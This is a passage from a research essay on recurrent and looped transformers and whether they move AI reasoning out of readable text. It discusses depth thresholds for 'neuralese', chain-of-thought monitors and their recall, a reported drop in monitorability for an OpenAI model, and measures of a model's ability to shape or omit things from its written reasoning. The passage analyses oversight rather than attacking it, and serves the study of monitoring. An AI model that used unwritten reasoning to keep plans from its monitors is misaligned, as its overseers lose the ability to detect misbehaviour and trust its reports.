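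(1 − *L*²ᴹ) / (1 − *L*²) × the squared noise added at each step

where *L* is the factor by which one step stretches an existing error. If errors grow by 10% per step (*L* = 1.1), the total after 6 steps is about 10 times the noise of a single step, and after 50 steps it is more than 65,000 times. Zou and colleagues see this as the reason why Coconut does badly at arithmetic.

With *L* = 0.9, however, the error levels off at about 5.3 times the noise of one step, no matter how long the chain is. A model that shrinks its errors this way would also tend to blur real differences between its earlier thoughts, but it could look those thoughts up again through attention, which the formula leaves out. The result explains one disadvantage of reasoning in vectors rather than in writing, but it doesn't prove that long chains of vectors must fail.

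### Keeping track of things that change

The better case for recurrence is about depth. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, a Google DeepMind paper, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) focus on *state tracking*, or keeping an up-to-date record of something that changes. They asked a fast version of Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered that the number was lower than 60, then lower than 41, then higher than 70.

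Information that a transformer hasn't written out as text never moves down to a lower layer, so each update to a record kept this way leaves it at least one layer higher, until it reaches the top layer. Running the layers several times at each position, as looped transformers do, allows more updates but still limits their number. Feeding the top layer's output into the bottom layer at the next position removes the limit, because the record can start again at the bottom with every token.

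Transformers can often avoid this problem. To work out whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones, a model can compare neighbouring pairs in one layer, combine the results in the next, and process 1,024 digits in ten layers. But some tasks are hard to shorten this way. Tirosh and colleagues trained two-layer models to follow repeated shuffles of five objects. An ordinary transformer could follow 6 shuffles but did no better than guessing at 12, even with eight times the training. A recurrent model of the same depth could follow all 16 that it had trained on.

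Written reasoning also gets around the limit, but Mozer and colleagues call it an inefficient workaround. They think it is fine for a model to work through a calculus problem in writing, but odd for it to keep writing down how two characters in a book are related. The case for using vectors instead of text is strongest for keeping track of facts like these, and a model could do that while still writing out its harder reasoning.

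### What recurrence costs in training

Suppose a model with three layers trains on a text of four tokens. Each layer needs only the output of the layer below, so the computer can run layer 1 on all four tokens at once, then layer 2, then layer 3, which takes three steps in a row. If the top layer's output for each token also feeds into the bottom layer for the next, the computer can't start on a token until the previous one has passed through all three layers, so the same text takes 12 steps in a row.

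The gap is very large at realistic sizes. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-layer model on sequences of 2,048 tokens in *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, a Microsoft project. One pass takes 24 layer steps in a row without recurrence, but would take 24 × 2,048 = 49,152 with exact recurrence from the last layer. The total arithmetic is nearly the same, but training chips are fast because they do many calculations at once, and exact recurrence would leave most of that capacity idle.

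The Microsoft team avoided this by approximating the recurrence. Their method first runs the model over the whole text without feedback and saves the hidden states. It then processes every other token again, giving each one the saved state of its neighbour, and finally processes the remaining tokens with the updated states. The three passes take 72 layer steps in a row and about twice the usual arithmetic. *T^2MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeats such a correction 16 times, but only through the middle layers. Tirosh and colleagues have an ordinary model process the text beforehand and supply all the vectors, so the new model can train on every position at once.

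The drawback of these shortcuts is that the model trains on short chains and then has to run on long ones. In the shuffling task, when Tirosh and colleagues took the vectors from an ordinary transformer, the new model learned to follow 12 shuffles but failed beyond the lengths it had trained on. When the vectors came from a small recurrent model that had trained the slow way, one token at a time, the new model got 96% right at 32 shuffles, twice the longest sequence in its training. More generally, Mozer and colleagues say that a model can track arbitrary changes indefinitely only if some of its training is truly sequential.

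Other methods try to speed up the sequential work or use a form of recurrence that needs less of it. *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) keeps the recurrence exact but confines it within each layer, and saves time by moving less data in and out of memory. *StepJEPA* (2026) gives each reasoning step private slots for drafts, so that training can refine all the steps in parallel and still match what the model does when it runs.

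Recurrence slows reinforcement learning relatively less than pretraining, as *AI 2027* assumed. A 24-layer model needs 240,000 sequential layer steps to write a 10,000-token answer, with or without recurrence. The training algorithm then processes the finished answer again to work out how to adjust the model. An ordinary transformer can do this forward pass in 24 steps because all the tokens are now known, while a recurrent one needs another 240,000. Recurrence therefore about doubles the number of sequential forward steps in reinforcement learning, but would multiply it by 10,000 in pretraining on a text of the same length.

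This advantage shrinks when a model reads far more than it writes. A coding agent might read 100,000 tokens of code before changing a few lines, and an ordinary transformer can read them all in parallel. The recurrent part of the design proposed in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) has to process every token of the prompt in order. It also has to rebuild this whole history whenever training changes the model, because the saved vectors are then out of date. Tirosh and colleagues avoid the slow reading by also training their model to read prompts without the extra vectors, but the recurrence then starts only when the model begins to write.

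### How far the revival has got

Microsoft appears to have done the largest published pretraining run with this kind of recurrence, on a model with 2.1 billion parameters. Qwen3-235B is more than a hundred times as large. Zhang, Tang and colleagues converted existing models of up to 8 billion parameters to use Coconut, but the converted models mostly ignored the vectors.

These models perform well for their size. The Microsoft model predicted text about as well as a transformer that runs its layers three times per token, and generated text only 9% more slowly than an ordinary transformer. In a follow-up, *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) added one extra vector step between each pair of tokens and compared the result with an ordinary transformer twice as deep. They measured text prediction in bits per byte, where lower is better. When both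 models were trained with the same computing budget, the largest in the study, the recurrent model scored 0.718 and the ordinary one 0.717. The recurrent model had about 46% fewer parameters and was trained on about half as much distinct text.

Equal performance with fewer parameters could interest a company that is short of memory or good training text. But it is a weak reason to rebuild everything around a new design, and nobody knows whether the result would hold for models a hundred times larger.

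A result from Cai and colleagues may matter more in practice, because their method needs no new pretraining. They added recurrence to a finished model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it briefly on maths. It scored 39.9% on GSM8k, against 35.8% for the same model given the same extra training without recurrence. Mozer and colleagues recommend a similar order for large models, with ordinary parallel pretraining first and recurrence added only later. If that works at scale, sequential pretraining would largely stop being an obstacle.

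Unlike Coconut, most of these newer designs still write ordinary tokens and pass the vector along with them, so a model could meet one of the definitions of neuralese without any change to its English. Zhang's proposed model sends its recurrent vector through 48 layers for each token. At five heavy operations per layer, the unbroken path would exceed Arike's limit of 10,000 after 42 tokens and Roger's limit of 100,000 after 417. It is unclear how much reasoning would move into the vectors. Zhang has published a design and says its gains in reasoning "remain to be established".

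### Whether past failures count against a switch

Arike argues that researchers have struggled with recurrent networks for 30 years, so any easy solution should have turned up by now. He adds that small changes to the transformer have also failed, which suggests that a successful neuralese model would need a drastically different architecture. Such a model would start at a disadvantage because it would lack the years of tuning that transformers have had.

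Much of the old trouble with recurrent networks came from their lack of attention. The training signal had to pass back through every step to reach an early word. If the signal shrinks by a tenth at each step, less than a thirty-thousandth of it is left after 100 steps. The network also had to fit everything it had read into a single vector of fixed size. In the 1990s, researchers struggled to train networks to remember a single bit across a long gap. Mozer and colleagues call this task "entirely trivial" for a transformer, because it can look back at the earlier input directly. A transformer with added recurrence can still do this, which also gives the training signal a short route to early words. The failures of the 1990s are therefore weak evidence about the hybrids of 2026.

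The newer results also weaken the claim about small changes. The lighter version of Microsoft's design adds only 0.3% more parameters, and Cai and colleagues attached theirs to a model someone else had already trained. Both improved on an ordinary transformer without a drastically different architecture.

Losing parallel training is a different kind of problem, and it matters more now than it did in the 1990s because parallel training is what made very large models affordable. Every method that keeps pretraining fast limits how the recurrence works or how long a chain the model learns from. Nobody has published a large language model that learned to use thousands of recurrent steps in a row, and this is better evidence against a quick switch away from natural language than the age of the problem.

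Hao told Quanta Magazine that latent reasoning might take a while to become mainstream, because companies had invested heavily in existing designs and would have to do a lot of re-engineering. AI systems that write most of a company's code would make that re-engineering much cheaper. Finding out whether the gains last beyond 2 billion parameters would still take a large and expensive training run, and a company with human researchers in charge could also decide to pay for one.

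## Looped transformers: more computation before each token

A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times at each position before it produces a token. All the positions in a training text can go through each loop together, which avoids the slow, position-by-position training that Coconut's kind of recurrence needs. The model does more computation before each token, but it still writes ordinary tokens and can still reason in English. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses a form of this design.

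### How Huginn works

The model that popularised the idea is Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has only eight layers. Two opening layers turn the text into vectors, a block of four middle layers runs over and over, and two closing layers turn the result into a prediction of the next token. Each pass through the middle block computes

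*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *R* is the four-layer block, *e* is the output of the opening layers, and *s*ᵢ is the state after loop *i*. The starting state *s*₀ is random noise. With 32 loops, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The block receives *e* again on every pass. Geiping and colleagues compare the loop to gradient descent, which finds an answer by improving a guess a little at a time. Each correction depends on both the data and the current guess, so the data has to be available at every step. Starting from noise pushes the model to learn a procedure that reaches the same result wherever it begins.

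In training, the number of loops varies at random. It averages 32, but is usually lower and occasionally much higher. The closing layers therefore learn to make a prediction after almost any number of loops, so whoever runs the finished model can choose how many to use. To work out how to adjust the layers, the training algorithm retraces the computation backwards. This takes a lot of memory, so it goes back through only the last eight loops.

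Huginn's first two large training runs failed. In the first, the hidden states for all the tokens in a text became almost identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third run worked after the team changed how the layers rescale their outputs and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's weights.

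The finished model solved none of the GSM8K maths problems with one loop and 42% of them with 32. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it came close to its best score after only eight loops. With 64 loops, a version made by averaging several saved copies of the model reached 47% on GSM8K.

Huginn got those GSM8K scores while writing out its steps. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested it without written steps and found that extra loops helped only slightly, leaving it far behind models that write out their reasoning. So the loops seem able to improve Huginn's written reasoning but not to replace it.

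### From 32 loops to two

Later looped models are larger or were trained on much more text, but they use fewer loops. The table uses Arike's count of five heavy operations per layer and includes an ordinary model for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Stored layers | Loops | Layers run per token | Heavy operations in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 8 | 32 on average in training | 132 | 660 |
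| Huginn, tested with more loops | 3.5 billion | 8 | 64 | 260 | 1,300 |
| Ouro, smaller version | 1.4 billion | 24 | 4 | 96 | 480 |
| Ouro, larger version | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 | 960 |
| Loopie | 20 billion | 27 | 2 | 54 | 270 |
| Qwen3-235B (ordinary) | 235 billion | 94 | 1 | 94 | 470 |

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* describes Ouro, a model from several universities and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn. Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers, and a small added component learns when to stop early on easy tokens. The smaller Ouro scored 82.4% on a set of competition maths problems, against 59.6% for an ordinary Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.4%, against 73.2% for the same Qwen3 model.

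This difference fits what the Ouro team found in smaller experiments. Models trained to memorise made-up biographies stored about two bits of information per parameter whether or not they looped. Looping helped much more with combining what a model had already learned. In one experiment, models had to work out nested arithmetic expressions without writing any steps. On the longest expressions, a three-layer model looped four times got 92% right, while an ordinary 12-layer model using the same amount of computation got 35%.

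Loopie is a *mixture-of-experts* model, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 2 billion of 20 billion. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that it runs each layer twice before moving on to the next, whereas Ouro runs the whole stack of layers and then starts again. Loopie tied with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a 2025 maths competition, at 83.75%, after pretraining on 3.5 trillion tokens compared with Qwen3's 36 trillion. It scored about four and a half points lower than the Qwen3 model on MMLU.

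Loopie is the largest of these looped models, but it runs each token through only slightly more than half as many layers as Qwen3-235B does. If the concern is how much reasoning a model can do between words, Loopie is less worrying than a large ordinary model. The looped architecture matters for readable reasoning only if models run many more loops.

### How many loops would count as neuralese

If a model like Qwen3-235B were trained to loop through all its layers, it would perform 470 heavy operations per loop. It would pass Arike's limit of 10,000 on its 22nd loop and Roger's limit of 100,000 on its 213th.

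Huginn would need many more loops, because each one adds only four layers, or 20 operations. It would pass the lower limit at 500 loops and the higher one at 5,000. Geiping and colleagues report using at most 64 in their benchmark tests.

Such numbers of loops are unattractive because they make answers slow. If an ordinary model writes 50 tokens a second, it finishes a 10,000-token answer in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If each loop takes as long as a normal pass, the same answer takes 73 minutes with 22 loops and almost 12 hours with 213. A looped model might need fewer tokens, but with 22 loops it would have to finish in about 450 to be as fast as the ordinary model.

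An ordinary model can reach the same serial depth by writing. In the time the looped model takes to produce one token with 22 loops, the ordinary model can write 22 tokens and chain together the same 10,340 operations. Loops are therefore worth using only when a vector preserves the intermediate result much better than words would, or when the model has no good examples of written reasoning to learn from. Geiping and colleagues use the second reason to argue for their design, since Huginn learns to use its loops from ordinary text.

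### What mathematicians have proved about depth

More depth provably helps with some problems. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) study two of them. One is a form of state tracking, such as following repeated shuffles of five objects, and the other is working out whether a route connects two places on a map. If standard conjectures hold, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve either problem for inputs of every length.

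A transformer with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed number of rounds of parallel work before each token. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers that write no intermediate steps inside a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve if its components can take majority votes.

Looping removes the limit if the number of loops can grow with the input. A model can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, so 1,024 shuffles take ten rounds and a million take 20. The number of loops therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of the input length, and Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one looped transformer with fixed parameters can handle inputs of any length this way. The number of written steps would have to grow faster than the logarithm, and widening the model would work even less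 well because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial.

These theorems are a weaker argument for looping large models than they might seem, because many large models already have 80 layers or more. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to track changes over sequences of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. The calculation shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them, but the depth that small models needed in their training experiments closely matched the theory.

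As far as anyone knows, written reasoning can do more than this modest amount of looping. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), as summarised in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), shows that if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial of the input length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, it can simulate any computer program. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P can't be shortened by combining pairs. If they are right, a looped model would need far more loops to solve those problems, or would have to write out its reasoning.

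However, the proofs about written reasoning don't depend on English. They use tokens to record the state of a simulated machine, and any code the model can read back would work. Theory gives a good reason for AI systems to keep taking many steps in sequence, but not for those steps to be readable by people.

### The case for many loops

*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces the deepest working example, InfiLoop, a tiny puzzle solver with 7 million parameters and a two-layer block. At its best, InfiLoop solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. The team also ran it for up to 24,960 layers on a fixed sample of puzzles. Arike counts five operations per layer, which gives 124,800 operations and exceeds Roger's limit. Roger counts four, which gives 99,840 and falls just below it.

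Li and colleagues first had to solve a problem they call "latent overthinking". In one experiment, an older solver called TRM got 62.2% of puzzles right after 468 layers but only 58.1% after 1,872, because its later loops overwrote correct answers. TRM replaces its whole state on every loop. InfiLoop moves only part of the way towards each new proposal:

new state = old state + *γ* × (proposal − old state)

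The model computes *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, from a score it gives the proposal. While InfiLoop was searching, *γ* averaged about 0.40. On the loop that completed the puzzle, it jumped to 0.91, so the model almost entirely accepted the solution. Every puzzle InfiLoop solved in this experiment was still solved 36 updates later.

Most of the benefit came early, however. Accuracy on the sample was 90.9% after 1,872 layers, 92.4% after 3,744 and 92.7% after 24,960, so the last gain of 0.3 percentage points took almost seven times as much computation. Sudoku also suits this method unusually well, since every puzzle has one correct solution for the loop to converge on. InfiLoop shows that very long loops can be stable, but it is weak evidence that they would help a language model.

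Vegesna and Dahal (2026), of the research company Q Labs, make a broader case for depth in *Computational depth is all you need*. They point out that frontier models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had in 2020, although companies have increased almost everything else by orders of magnitude. When the researchers held a language model's width fixed and added layers, it kept improving up to 128 layers. This required a component that feeds the output of an earlier block back in every eight layers, much as Huginn's loop receives its input again.

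Vegesna and Dahal estimate that their techniques make training 1.6 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations, a small training run, and project a factor of 3.1 at 10²⁶. The projection covers a millionfold increase in computation and depends on a small difference between two fitted exponents, 0.1112 and 0.1168, so it could easily be wrong. Their models add new layers instead of repeating old ones, but the result still matters for readable reasoning because extra layers add serial depth just as loops do. Vegesna and Dahal recommend increasing written reasoning and depth together, at least until researchers are good at putting latent reasoning into words.

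*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of depth in four-layer models trained with up to 12 loops, so each extra loop helped less. If that pattern continued, going from 16 loops to 32 would help about as much as going from one to two, but would take 16 extra passes instead of one.

### Why language models use only a few

More loops also make training less stable. The Ouro team started with eight loops, but the training loss (the measure of prediction error) kept spiking, so they cut the number to four. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), which develops a method for training with more loops, reports that some runs never recovered from such spikes.

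A model may also get worse when it runs more loops than it did in training. On a set of olympiad problems, the larger Ouro model, after further training on written reasoning, scored 76.4% with four loops, 71.9% with five and 39.3% with eight. Huginn did better with extra loops, but it had been trained with a random number of them. A company that trained a model with a small fixed number of loops therefore couldn't count on more loops to improve the model's answers, though they might after some extra training.

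A more serious problem is that each loop adds computation. Running a model four times takes about as much computation as running a model with four times as many parameters once, and Gao and colleagues say that the larger model usually performs better. They would compare Huginn, at 32 loops, with an ordinary model of 112 billion parameters, while Geiping and colleagues themselves put Huginn's training computation close to that of a 32-billion-parameter model. The estimates differ because Gao and colleagues multiply all the parameters by 32, although only the middle block repeats. By either estimate, Huginn's scores were poor for the amount of computation it used.

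Loopie beat an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model that took the same time to train, pulling ahead after about 600 billion tokens. It did about 42% more arithmetic per token, but training took no longer because a model with fewer stored layers uses less memory, which let the team process larger batches and keep the chips busier. This is a real advantage for anyone paying for training, though it comes from better use of hardware as well as better reasoning.

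Other comparisons mostly support using few loops. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that recent studies mostly find that looped models perform worse than ordinary ones when both use the same computing power. *SMELT* (2026) compared models with the same computation per token, number of parameters and memory for earlier tokens, and also found that two loops worked best. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites a study in which adding a loop helped much less than adding a block with its own parameters.

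*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a result more favourable to looping. With four or five loops, a model matched one about twice its size on reasoning tests when both were trained with the same computing power, but did worse overall. This agrees with Ouro's strong maths scores and unchanged capacity for facts. Looping may therefore become more attractive if companies let models look up facts and care mainly about how well the models reason.

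### Making loops cheaper

Looping also takes up memory when people use the model. A transformer stores vectors for every earlier token for use in attention, and a looped transformer normally stores a separate set for each loop. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) says this can make many loops impractical on devices with little memory.

In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to cut these costs by training models whose states settle down. A state that another loop would leave unchanged is a *fixed point*. Once a model is close to one, the route it took hardly matters, so the computer can skip much of the work that depends on that route:

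- In pretraining, the algorithm can trace back through only the last few loops.
- When the model writes, it can store the vectors from each token's last loop and discard the rest.
- When it reads a prompt, a smaller network can predict where the loops would have ended, which made reading up to 1.79 times as fast.
- In reinforcement learning, the algorithm can start from the saved final states, which halved the time for each update, though generating the answers still took most of the time.

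How well these shortcuts work depends on how the model was trained. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with a fixed number of loops saw its GSM8K score fall from 50.6% to 21.2% when it kept only the last set of vectors. Models trained with a varying number of loops cut the memory used for these vectors to a third and lost at most 0.4 points on average across a range of tests. Nobody has published a test of the full set of shortcuts on a frontier-sized model.

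Loops require few resources once the state has almost stopped changing, but by then they do little useful work. If a model settles after ten loops, running it for 100 adds little hidden reasoning. If companies adopt this kind of training, the loop count will overstate how much their models can think without writing.

One of the shortcuts keeps only the vectors from the last loop, which lets the first loop at the next position look them up. Information can then go from a late stage of one position to an early stage of the next without passing through a word, so in principle the chain of unwritten steps can grow with the length of the text. This path probably carries little extra reasoning in these models, because the shortcut works only when the late states are predictable and because pretraining never uses the path.

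Huginn can make the same connection more directly. Geiping and colleagues started each token's loop from the previous token's final state instead of from noise, without further training, and the model needed one or two fewer loops on average. People can therefore give a looped transformer some of Coconut's recurrence by changing how they run it, and the change would not be visible in the model's written reasoning.

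### Reading the state after each loop

Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, so any intermediate state could have been the last one. Researchers can therefore pass each state through the final layers to see what the model would have output if it had stopped there.

In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) tracked how Huginn's answer probabilities changed from loop to loop on 260 multiple-choice questions. One question asked what starfish are, given that they aren't fish. Over 30 loops, Huginn first spread its probability across the four options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". It switched answers like this in 32% of cases, and 52% of the switches ended at the correct answer. The answer it switched from was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Huginn took 54% more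 loops to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

That is more than anyone can usually see inside a single forward pass, and it would help a monitor tell whether a model had considered a different answer. But the experiment gave the model four answers to choose from, so Cui and Ye knew which answers to look for. Seeing that the model moved from "fish" to "echinoderm" also doesn't reveal why it moved. On arithmetic problems, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* also decoded Huginn's states and found no clear sequence in which intermediate results appeared before final ones.

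These decoded states also lack the text bottleneck that makes written reasoning informative. Huginn passes all 5,280 numbers in its hidden state from each loop to the next and doesn't use the decoded word, so that word need not contain the important part of the reasoning.

How easily researchers can read the states also depends on the type of loop. Ouro learns to predict a token after every pass through its stack, so its states should be readable in the same way. Loopie repeats each layer before moving on to the next. After the second run of its fifth layer, for example, it still has 22 layers to go before it can predict a token. Gao and colleagues chose that order because it performed better in long training runs and was easier to spread across many chips.

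## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's study of unwritten reasoning

On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in its new model GPT-6 Astra. According to Hashim, the site's source was an unnamed person "with knowledge of Astra's development". The Information compared the design to Huginn's and said OpenAI was limiting its use of looping to keep the chain of thought legible. Until then, looping had mostly been used in research models such as Ouro and Loopie.

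### The leak and OpenAI's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kokotajlo was just as alarmed. Safety researchers had long feared that competition would push a leading company to give up readable reasoning for better performance. Looping gives companies a commercial reason to do this, because it can get better performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

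Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered within hours. He wrote that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny the recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

If that number is right, Astra almost certainly falls short of neuralese as Arike and Roger define it. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, but GPT-3 had 96 layers. If GPT-4 had 100, Astra would run each token through at most 200 layers, or 1,000 heavy operations by Arike's count. Arike's limit is ten times that and Roger's is a hundred times, so the conclusion would change only if the guess about GPT-4 were far too low.

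Greenblatt was still worried that OpenAI might have trained Astra to use many more loops than it runs for customers, which would let it increase the number later with very little work. He also worried that other companies might respond with deeper loops of their own. Increasing the number is easy only if training prepared the model for a varying number of loops, as Huginn's did and Ouro's did not. An ordinary transformer has no such setting, because any extra layers have to be there during training. Looping is therefore more worrying for what it would let a company do later than for what Astra does now.

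Some safety researchers objected to even a small step in this direction because they wanted a norm that no company weakens monitoring to gain performance. This norm is close to the categorical rule against recurrence described earlier, and Pachocki's number does not address their objection.

Three months later the design was still unconfirmed. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) describes Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer. OpenAI has confirmed the limit on depth, but the claim that Astra is looped is based on The Information's source and Pachocki's decision not to deny it.

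### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI was the first to report that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. It published the results on 3 September in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes its tests of the model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as reporting "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models.

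OpenAI had introduced tests of this kind in December 2025 in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which argues that reading a model's reasoning can work far better than watching only its actions and outputs. In these tests, a second AI model, the monitor, looks for misbehaviour in records of what the first model did. The score is the monitor's *recall*, the share of misbehaviour it catches.

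OpenAI used three kinds of monitor on Astra. One received the model's inputs and chain of thought, another received its inputs, outputs and tool use without the reasoning, and a full-context monitor received both the reasoning and the actions, like the monitor OpenAI runs on Astra in practice. Action-only monitors did better on Astra than on earlier models, but the full-context monitor did worse. According to OpenAI, as quoted by The Stack, its recall was "significantly lower" on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

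The comparison by length is useful because Astra writes less than Sol. A shorter chain of thought gives a monitor less evidence, which could explain part of the overall drop. But if the gap remains between outputs of similar length, the text Astra does write must also be less revealing.

The drop was uneven, and on some tests monitors caught Astra about as often as Sol. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI and first author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, said that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions still worked reliably. That is compatible with a significant decline, since a monitor can still be useful after its recall falls far from near-perfect. But it does mean that OpenAI's monitoring now depends more on Astra's actions and less on its written reasoning.

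Astra still had to write out hard reasoning. In one test, OpenAI gave it extra maths problems to solve alongside its main task, and used a full-context monitor to check for irrelevant maths. Astra could solve the problems, but the monitor detected the maths every time. Telling the monitor what kind of thing to look for made detection easier, but the result is what one would expect from a model that still needs text for long calculations and uses words in roughly their normal sense.

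If later models show similar declines, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that its current systems would detect many kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also reports in its safety overview for Astra that it now monitors all external use of the model that involves tools, which takes significant computing power.

### Did looping cause the drop?

Korbak thought not. He attributed it to a jump in intelligence, and ruled out both the architecture and any direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the talk of Astra "hiding" its reasoning as rumour and questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought. A stronger model may just need fewer written steps, much as an experienced accountant writes down less than a trainee.

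The benchmark evidence for this explanation is mixed. On ARC-AGI-3, which combines logic puzzles with tests of generalisation, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol 7.8%. But on an index of coding tasks from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, Raschka found Astra at the frontier but not far ahead. Whether Astra's ability rose enough to explain the drop in monitorability therefore depends on which benchmark is used to measure ability.

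Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 doesn't settle the matter either. The system card reports the drop relative to Sol, whose depth OpenAI has not disclosed. Companies have good reason to make models shallower, since shallower models answer faster. If Sol had 60 layers and Astra ran 200 per token, Astra would be within a factor of two of a 100-layer GPT-4 but still more than three times as deep as the model it replaced. These layer counts are invented, but nothing OpenAI has published rules them out.

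In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) gave three reasons why OpenAI could rely less and less on reading chains of thought. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges in training, which blurs the line between what it supervises and the reasoning it tries to leave unsupervised. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And as pretraining improves, they become "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all".

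That list does not include recurrence, and all three trends would continue even in a company that did not use looped transformers. This makes the list more troubling for the future of readable reasoning than the leak was. Pachocki had an interest in playing down the design his company had just been criticised for, but he was also admitting that OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking its models was getting weaker.

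### The November study

OpenAI's researchers then tried to separate the causes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, including Pachocki, 10 November 2026) studied four influences on a model: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models.

They tracked two indirect measures of monitorability. *No-CoT capability* is how hard a task a model can do without writing any reasoning. If a model can do a harmful task that way, its chain of thought may show no sign of the task to a monitor. *CoT controllability* is how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as to reason only in lower-case letters. A model that can shape its reasoning text at will might be able to leave things out of it.

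| Influence | What Wang and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | Improves no-CoT reasoning |
| Architecture | Some changes improve no-CoT reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase CoT controllability |
| Model-generated data | Can increase CoT controllability |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as companies scale towards more intelligent systems. Their claim is stronger than the system card's, which was about one model and warned of what might follow.

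In September, Korbak, then on OpenAI's staff, had ruled out architecture as the cause of Astra's decline. But two months later, he and his former colleagues listed architecture in the study among the things that can improve unwritten reasoning. Both statements could be true if the architectural changes that matter are ones Astra lacks or uses very lightly. The finding does confirm that the effect critics of looping worried about is real.

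Researchers can apply both measures to ordinary tasks with known answers, without having to catch a model misbehaving. But the measures only test ability, and Wang and colleagues call them imperfect proxies. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning because it gets more answers right that way. Similarly, a model's ability to avoid capital letters on request doesn't show that it can keep a plan out of its written reasoning, or that it would.

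### Why better prediction means less writing

Of the four influences, perplexity matters most for the future of natural language, because nearly everyone who builds language models is trying to lower it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

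In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training better predictors, and that other techniques mostly make use of it. He proposes that companies use perplexity as a common measure of how advanced their models are, and he published some of OpenAI's measurements as a start.

People often write down only the result of their thinking, and a model that gets better at predicting those results gets better at reasoning without words. This is a reason to expect better predictors to need less written reasoning. Suppose a web page contains "17 × 24 = 408" without any working. To give "408" a high probability, the model has to work out the product in the forward pass that follows the equals sign. It can't write notes first, because in ordinary pretraining the next token is already fixed. The same is true when it predicts the last line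 of a proof, a doctor's diagnosis or a corrected line of code.

In the December compilation, draganover collects evidence that perplexity is strongly linked to unwritten reasoning. The lower the perplexity of a base model (a model straight after pretraining), the more the finished model can do without a chain of thought. The link could have been weak, because many other things also lower perplexity, such as knowing more names or imitating an author's style more closely. draganover also writes that improvements in perplexity "consistently lead to" better unwritten reasoning, but the correlation can't establish this, because models with lower perplexity are also newer, larger and trained on different data. The arithmetic example does give a plausible reason to expect part of the link to be causal.

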